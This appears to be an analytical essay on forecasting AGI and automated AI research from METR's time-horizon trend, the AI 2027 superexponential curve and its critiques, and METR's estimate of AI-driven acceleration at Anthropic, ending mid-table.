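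They also plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the graph was almost identical to METR's. So the straight line on METR's graph may really show growing ability, which is good evidence that progress has been steady. But a forecaster who wants to predict when a "one-year" AI will arrive also needs the graph's labels in hours to be right.

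METR bases those labels only on successful human attempts, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it used an expert's estimate because it had no usable times. In a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope, but testing this requires data that METR hasn't published.

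METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of estimates and answers to common questions, adds that the people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand. They are like new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. If someone who knew the code needed a quarter of the time, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to 10 hours of their work, a difference of two doublings, or about seven months on the current trend.

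### Checkable tasks and other work

A program can mark METR's tasks, but it can't mark most work. The difference matters because developers train AI with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when success is quick and easy to check, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where results may take years and people may still disagree about them.

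METR has said for some time that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, and that AI agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. In its November update, it added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Even so, METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

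The grade rose from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, which suggests that judgment is improving too. But a few tasks and a verbal grade aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well the company's agents do work that its researchers delegate to them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. On this evidence, the 50% horizon is somewhere near three hours for OpenAI's everyday research, compared with 40 hours on METR's tasks, a gap of 3.7 doublings. If agents improve at the same pace on both kinds of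 work, their horizon on OpenAI's research is about 13 months behind METR's graph.

AI could be much further behind in other occupations. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method may not apply at all to some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of job tasks, in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it.

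This premise probably matters most for AGI, because the term usually means a system with broad abilities. A forecaster who uses the software trend to date AGI assumes that other abilities either keep pace or don't matter. Suppose instead that the horizon for some essential kind of work is a thousand times shorter than the one for software. Reaching today's software horizon would take ten more doublings, which is three years if each doubling takes 3.6 months and almost six years if each takes seven.

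### How reliable is reliable enough?

Most jobs require a success rate higher than 50%, but METR uses 50% largely because that is the horizon it can estimate most precisely from its data. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date by a fixed amount.

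The size of the delay depends on the shape of the curve. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as in the example above, the 80% horizon is two doublings below the 50% horizon, which is about seven months of progress. The 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings below, or two years. Ord suggests a different curve. He supposes that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time, so that its chance of success halves with every additional stretch of length *h*, just as a radioactive substance decays:

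*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours then has an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. On this curve, requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% delays the forecast date by 22 months.

Both calculations treat failure as random, but much of it depends on the task. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the full data. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An employer who knew which tasks an AI could do would find it much more dependable than "50%" suggests. But someone asking whether the AI is general has more reason to doubt it, because trying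 again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

The standard makes a large difference to the evidence from inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer and investor Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons. For METR's side, he uses horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. These are 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives the company horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google, and adds that by Naam's account the gap has roughly tripled since June.

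If the gap really is growing that fast, adding a fixed delay, such as a year, to the graph's date would be a mistake. I would put less weight on the 80% comparison than Naam does, though, because researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection he discusses. If a fifth of the tasks are like that, even a perfect AI could succeed at no more than 80% of them, however short they are, and its measured 80% horizon would be close to zero. Such tasks affect the 50% comparison much less.

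### If compute grows more slowly

The graph's horizontal axis is time, but models improved because developers bought more compute and improved their methods. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually flatten out, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks so much like an exponential that the data can't show where it would level off. These are good reasons not to fit that curve to past data, but they don't show what would happen if growth in compute or progress in methods changed.

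In the earlier example, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or 3.9 doublings. The horizon currently doubles 3.3 times a year, so each of its doublings takes about 1.2 doublings of effective compute. The table gives rough estimates of how long the horizon would take, starting in November 2026, to grow fiftyfold from a work week of 40 hours to a work year of 2,000 if that ratio stayed the same.

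| Growth in inputs | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon reaches a work year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold | 3.6 months | July 2028 |
| Compute 2.2-fold (half as many doublings), algorithms 3-fold | 5.1 months | April 2029 |
| Both at half as many doublings | 7.2 months | April 2030 |
| No growth in compute, algorithms 3-fold | 8.9 months | January 2031 |

The third row is more plausible than the second if better algorithms depend on larger training runs and more experiments, as some evidence suggests. In that case the last row is too optimistic, because algorithmic progress would also slow when compute stopped growing.

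The calculation leaves out test-time compute and how developers divide their training budgets. Some of the faster progress since 2024 may have come from moving compute into reinforcement learning, whose share of the budget can't keep growing. AI could also make progress faster by speeding up the research that produces these gains, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much it already does.

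### Which horizon would be AGI?

The trend gives a date only when someone chooses a threshold for task length. In its 2025 paper, METR used one month of work, or 167 hours, and predicted that AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years, but it did not call this AGI. A forecaster might instead choose a year of work, because an AI that can carry out a year-long project could presumably do what most employees do. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to found a company or complete a doctorate might choose three years or more.

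A work year is 50 times today's 40-hour time horizon, so reaching it would take 5.6 doublings. That is about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 39 months if it doubles every seven.

| Threshold | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
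| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | March 2030 | April 2033 |

Raising the threshold from one work year to three adds only six months at the faster pace, so two people who disagree about the threshold should still expect similar dates. The doubling time affects the dates more than the threshold does. Uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as the choice between one year and three. Every date in the faster column would be 3.6 months later if the true horizon today were 20 hours, and 3.6 months earlier if it were 80.

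These dates look precise because they assume that the threshold is a length of task. METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, many jobs contain few tasks longer than a week. A teacher's or an accountant's year is mostly a series of shorter tasks, connected by what the person remembers about the pupils or clients. An AI with a 40-hour horizon may already exceed the task length such a job requires and still be unable to do the job. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon does not let AI automate all jobs, and a longer horizon does not remove any of them: the AI performs like a newcomer who lacks context, the test tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

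Nobody is likely to test a one-year threshold directly. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, which for a 2,000-hour task would take 8,000 hours, or four years of skilled work, to produce one data point. The task lengths at that end of the graph will have to be estimates.

It is also unclear whether any finite horizon is enough for AGI. An AI could have an enormous horizon on software tasks that a program can grade and still lack the judgment or breadth that AGI implies. An AI that could do everything people can do might also succeed more than half the time at tasks of every length. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity, which is one reason some forecasters assume that the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. In their simplest model, Lifland and colleagues avoid picking a horizon by extrapolating coding uplift instead, but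 nobody has yet observed the level of uplift that amounts to an Automated Coder either.

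## The AI 2027 forecast: how the assumed shape of a curve sets the date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast to assume that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) about a year later. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when coding would be automated. It starts from METR's graph, but its early dates depend mostly on the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth, which METR's data could neither confirm nor rule out.

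### A superhuman coder and two ways to date it

AI 2027 forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. Using 5% of its computing budget, the leading AI company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run, so it is much narrower than AGI. The scenario's later dates depend on a separate forecast of how quickly automated coding leads to automated research and then to superintelligence.

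The first method extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the median estimate for the first doubling is 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of work, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Lifland's threshold was high partly because METR's tests differ from real work, and he thought six months would be enough if top engineers were timed on real work. The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

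Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant ("exponential" growth), a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before ("superexponential" growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In all three cases the model also speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research, so even the "exponential" case is faster than exponential.

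Lifland preferred the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human's eight-hour score, and then how long it would take to close the remaining gaps to a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, including 18 months to reach a long enough horizon, 7 to become fast and cheap, 6 to work without outside feedback and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the same gaps, and their medians add up to about 75 months. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032.

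A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this method has a poor record, because people find new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. One reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, although people did once think that mastering chess would require general intelligence. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for gaps missing from the list, and FutureSearch allowed almost 15.

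### How the curve reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.9²*D* + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)*D* = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds 10*D*. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit within 50 months. At the model's median of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, which falls in December 2028.

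The same rule gives the horizon *H* after *t* months:

*H* = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that, the formula gives no meaningful horizon. The pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal calculated the horizon for 2030 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and got a complex number.

The table shows how long various thresholds take to reach from March 2025, leaving out research speedups and the smaller adjustments.

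| 80% horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 work years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| 1,200 work years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months (November 2033) | 41 months (August 2028) |
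| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months (December 2028) |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, this puts their dates 28 months apart, but on the superexponential curve the gap is only eight months. Raising Lifland's threshold another 120-fold on that curve delays his date by four more months.

The starting level also has little effect on the date if the curve is superexponential. If the best AI of March 2025 had had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, it would have needed 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's threshold. Those would add more than 13 years at a constant doubling time, but only eight months on the superexponential curve. According to titotal, a Reddit user ran the published code with this starting level, and the most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, because more than half of the simulated futures don't use this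 curve.

Lifland replied that one shouldn't lower the starting level without changing anything else. On the same curve, an AI with half the horizon is one doubling further back, and that doubling takes 5 months instead of 4.5. The limit is then 50 months away instead of 45, and the difference is the time the extra doubling takes. This shows that the curve is consistent, but it doesn't justify placing the limit in 2028.

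The date depends on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With Lifland's threshold, the wait is 51 months if the reduction is 5%, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Changing this percentage by five points therefore moves the date more than multiplying the threshold by 120. METR's data gave some basis for the first doubling time, and the model used a range of about 2.5 to 9 months for it. The 10% was a judgment, and the April model used it as a fixed value.

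### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 titotal objected mainly to the choice of curve. "Superexponential" describes any curve that grows faster than an exponential, and there are infinitely many. titotal fitted two to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. The first, the type used in the model, gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The second, which accelerates more gently, gave a horizon of a few months.

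titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to ignore, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
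| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves have already proved wrong. METR's time-horizon estimate for November 2026 is about 40 hours at 50% reliability, well short of even Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours at 80%. METR's long-run trend has proved too slow. The remaining curves give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2031, or never.

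Lifland and Jurkovic argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. Lifland and Jurkovic also pointed to the shorter doubling time that METR found for 2024. When titotal replied that this could just as well be a new, faster exponential or a one-off gain, they agreed it was weak evidence. They withdrew a further argument, that companies had started releasing models sooner after training them, because titotal showed that it implied slower progress.

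But they kept the superexponential curve, and Lifland is now more confident in it. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he puts a 90% probability on superexponential growth, measured against effective compute instead of calendar time. His main argument is that AI will eventually outdo the best humans at tasks of every length, which would give it an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling could never reach that.

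The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that METR counts only the times of people who succeed. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds at 30% of such tasks. METR's method would put the AI's 50% horizon below an hour, even though the AI does better than almost everyone. A superhuman AI might therefore have a finite horizon.

Even if Lifland is right, his argument shows only that the curve eventually bends upwards. Filan asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland replied that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations. He had estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be without checking what his estimates implied for the curve, and had given a little weight to fitting past data.

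When titotal ran the April model backwards with research speedups included, the superexponential curve did not fit METR's earlier results well. The model put the speedup from AI assistance at about 1.1 in 2025 but about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down in 2022. The authors traced this to a bug, which Lifland and Jurkovic describe in a December 2025 correction. In their example, AI should have sped up algorithmic progress 1.87-fold by the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06-fold. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. The corrected superexponential curve fits the past much better, though the authors admit this is partly luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

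titotal also complained that judgment decided much of what looked like data analysis. The supplement shows a curve, fitted to RE-Bench scores, that reaches the target in 2026, but the simulation never used it. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The curve itself relied on a guess that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal let the data set the ceiling, the fit implied that AI was already close to its maximum score.

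The authors reasonably rejected that ceiling, because people had already scored much higher. They conceded that the write-up was unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little point, and they dropped the step from their next model. But they defended using judgment, because nobody has data on the last steps to a superhuman coder and they considered a model plus intuition better than intuition alone. They have since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

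The caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website said that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and neither method had produced the curve. Alexander and Kokotajlo nevertheless posted versions of the graph with new AI results as evidence for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to tell. The authors apologised, and later found an error that had made the curve too steep in 2025. They argued that the error had understated their case, because new models looked less impressive next to a steeper curve.

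Lifland had already made larger changes in May 2025, after criticism from another reader, Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second. The biggest change to the first method was to model diminishing returns to research better, which added 13 months. He also made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons get longer, which added five months. The revised models gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland said the chance would be considerably lower, but still above 10%, for someone who ruled out superexponential growth from any cause except AI speeding up research.

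### The year in the title

In a note from November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their modal year for superhuman AI and that their medians were later. Many readers had taken the title *AI 2027* to mean that they expected it that year. Allowing for things outside the model, the median for the superhuman coder was 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's forecasters explain in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that they added about a year because governments might intervene, a geopolitical crisis might break out, and AI companies might have setbacks or other priorities.

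The mixture of curves helps to explain why the mode and the median differ. The superexponential curves give dates within a few years of each other, while the other curves give dates spread over decades. In the original version of the first method, Lifland's most likely year was 2026, his median was August 2027, and he gave a 10% chance to a date after 2039.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2027 when he and Lifland started on the story in early 2024, so the year in the title did not come from the model. As Lifland recalls on AXRP, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long projects, and that companies had barely begun training it for those. He also knew of no benchmark that looked likely to remain unsaturated after 2027. In February 2025 his median moved to 2028, mainly because the second method convinced him. By then, changing the story's dates would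 have taken a lot of work, and 2027 still seemed plausible. The model was therefore a check on a date its makers already had in mind, which is a reason to give less weight to its agreement with that date.

The AI Futures Project complained that some newspapers, reporting on its next model in January 2026, had presented the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view. The date came from Lifland's parameters, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

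### Grading the story

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions for its authors to compare its timeline with real progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score was 74.5%, well below the 85% predicted for mid-2025.

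At 65% of the pace, events that are 13 months away in the story would take 20 months. The step from automated coding to superintelligence, which occupies 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and research staff. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. It calculated that a 75% pace would bring an Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, in mid-2027.

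The grade depends heavily on how it is calculated. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. Research speedup got a low grade partly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. By the end of the year, the actual speedup had only reached their estimate for the start.

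AI 2027's good grades on revenue and benchmarks are evidence that its authors can forecast well a year or two ahead. They are much weaker evidence for the superexponential curve, whose predictions have barely begun to differ from those of other curves. METR's 50% horizon grew about 40-fold in the 20 months to November 2026. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve gives 48-fold growth over that time, even without research speedups, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 22-fold. The measured growth is closer to the superexponential figure, but a constant doubling time of about 3.7 months fits just as well, and METR changed its tasks during the period. The two explanations should be easier to tell apart by September 2027, when total growth would be nearly 1,400-fold on the superexponential curve and less than 300-fold with a constant 3.7-month doubling time.

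The grades so far can't test the threshold or the predicted one-year gap between automated coding and superintelligence, because the scenario's superhuman coder doesn't exist yet. Stretching the remaining dates by a constant factor also assumes that the scenario has the right shape and is wrong only about speed. In August the AI Futures Project itself listed the dispute over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. It now gives more weight to coding uplift because it thinks the shape of the curve matters much less there.

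## Forecasts of automated AI research after METR's study of Anthropic

In the *AI 2027* scenario, automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year because AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them. *AI 2027* had little data on how much AI was speeding up that research. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate, based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027.

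METR's main measurement was how fast benchmark scores were rising. A forecaster who uses it to predict automated AI research by 2027 also has to assume that AI caused the rise and that its effect will keep growing.

### When the loop speeds up

Better AI lets a company do more research, and more research produces better AI. This loop does not have to speed up, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

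Suppose AI does all the research, so that an AI twice as capable does it twice as fast, and each doubling of capability takes *m* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *m*/2 times as long as the last. If *m* is 1.6 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes less than ten months, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years, as on the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. If *m* is 2, progress stays exponential. If *m* is 2.4, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

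Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a simple formula for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour doubles and compute stays the same, the pace of research rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, not 2. The loop then speeds up only if *m* is below 1.46. With *m* at 1.6, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last. The same assumption about ideas therefore gives runaway growth if compute grows as fast as AI labour, and a gradual slowdown if compute stays the same.

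The formula also assumes that doubling labour always speeds up research by the same proportion, however scarce compute becomes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the "elasticity of substitution", which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. The table shows how much faster research would go with other values, if labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

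| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times | No limit |

Past data can't easily show which row is right. AI companies have hired people and bought chips at the same time, so nobody has seen what a tenfold rise in labour does on its own.

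### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its current model around this loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks, which gives the company more labour for running experiments. AI also gains "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Both speed up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute further.

The model has three main milestones. The Automated Coder (AC) only has to replace software engineers. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also needs the judgment to direct research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is what the group means by AGI.

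The model's date for the AC depends on how much effective compute an AC takes, which the group first estimated from time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New data from METR accounted for part of the change, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

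The August update added coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue as two other ways to set the requirement. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The simple uplift model, which extrapolates the growth of uplift minus 1, gave Kokotajlo a date of May 2028. Changing one input moves this date by at most a year, but someone who trusts Anthropic's staff surveys would change two.

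In those surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. With a current uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the AC arrives in May 2027, a year before Kokotajlo's date.

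The measured rate is also very sensitive to the early uplift figure, because little remains after subtracting 1. The uncorrected doubling time would be 1.4 months instead of two if the true uplift at the start was 1.1, and 2.7 months if it was 1.5.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the AC. However, he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. Their final forecasts, after adjusting for what the model leaves out, were much further apart:

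| Forecaster | 10% chance of an AC by | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept his close to the model's output.

In August, the group also clarified that its dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that the dates allowed for regulation and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

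### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly for analysing data.

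The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

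The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.) With only the public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed.

When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could be the better guide to its progress.

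METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

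Outsiders can check the 1.9 figure only in part and the 80% figure hardly at all. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

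Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. The benchmark data give an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they can't show whether Anthropic's speedup is above or below 2.

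### From a speedup to 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the total speedup is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is about 0.7. This figure depends heavily on both of METR's estimates:

| Total speedup | AI's part if it accounts for 80% | If it accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
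| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgment) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgment) | 2.6 | 2 |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The all-developer estimate would put AI's contribution close to that range. Much of the surprise therefore comes from treating Anthropic's own models as the better guide.

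Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Training compute also contributes to progress, and its growth hasn't sped up, so software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter about equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the software speedup. Cotra widened the software range to 2 to 3, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and she guesses that the uplift needed today is about 10.

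This helps to explain why the AI Futures Model was so far off. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the modelled chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November was less than 4%. In August he had estimated coding uplift at 2. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the productivity of all research labour would make software progress 1.46 times as fast. With Cotra's assumptions about training compute, overall progress would then be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. An overall speedup of 1.7 would require an uplift of roughly 4 to 5, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In its preliminary diagnosis, the group considered changes to both the inputs and the structure of the model, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

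To get new dates for the SAR, the group used several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of its model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
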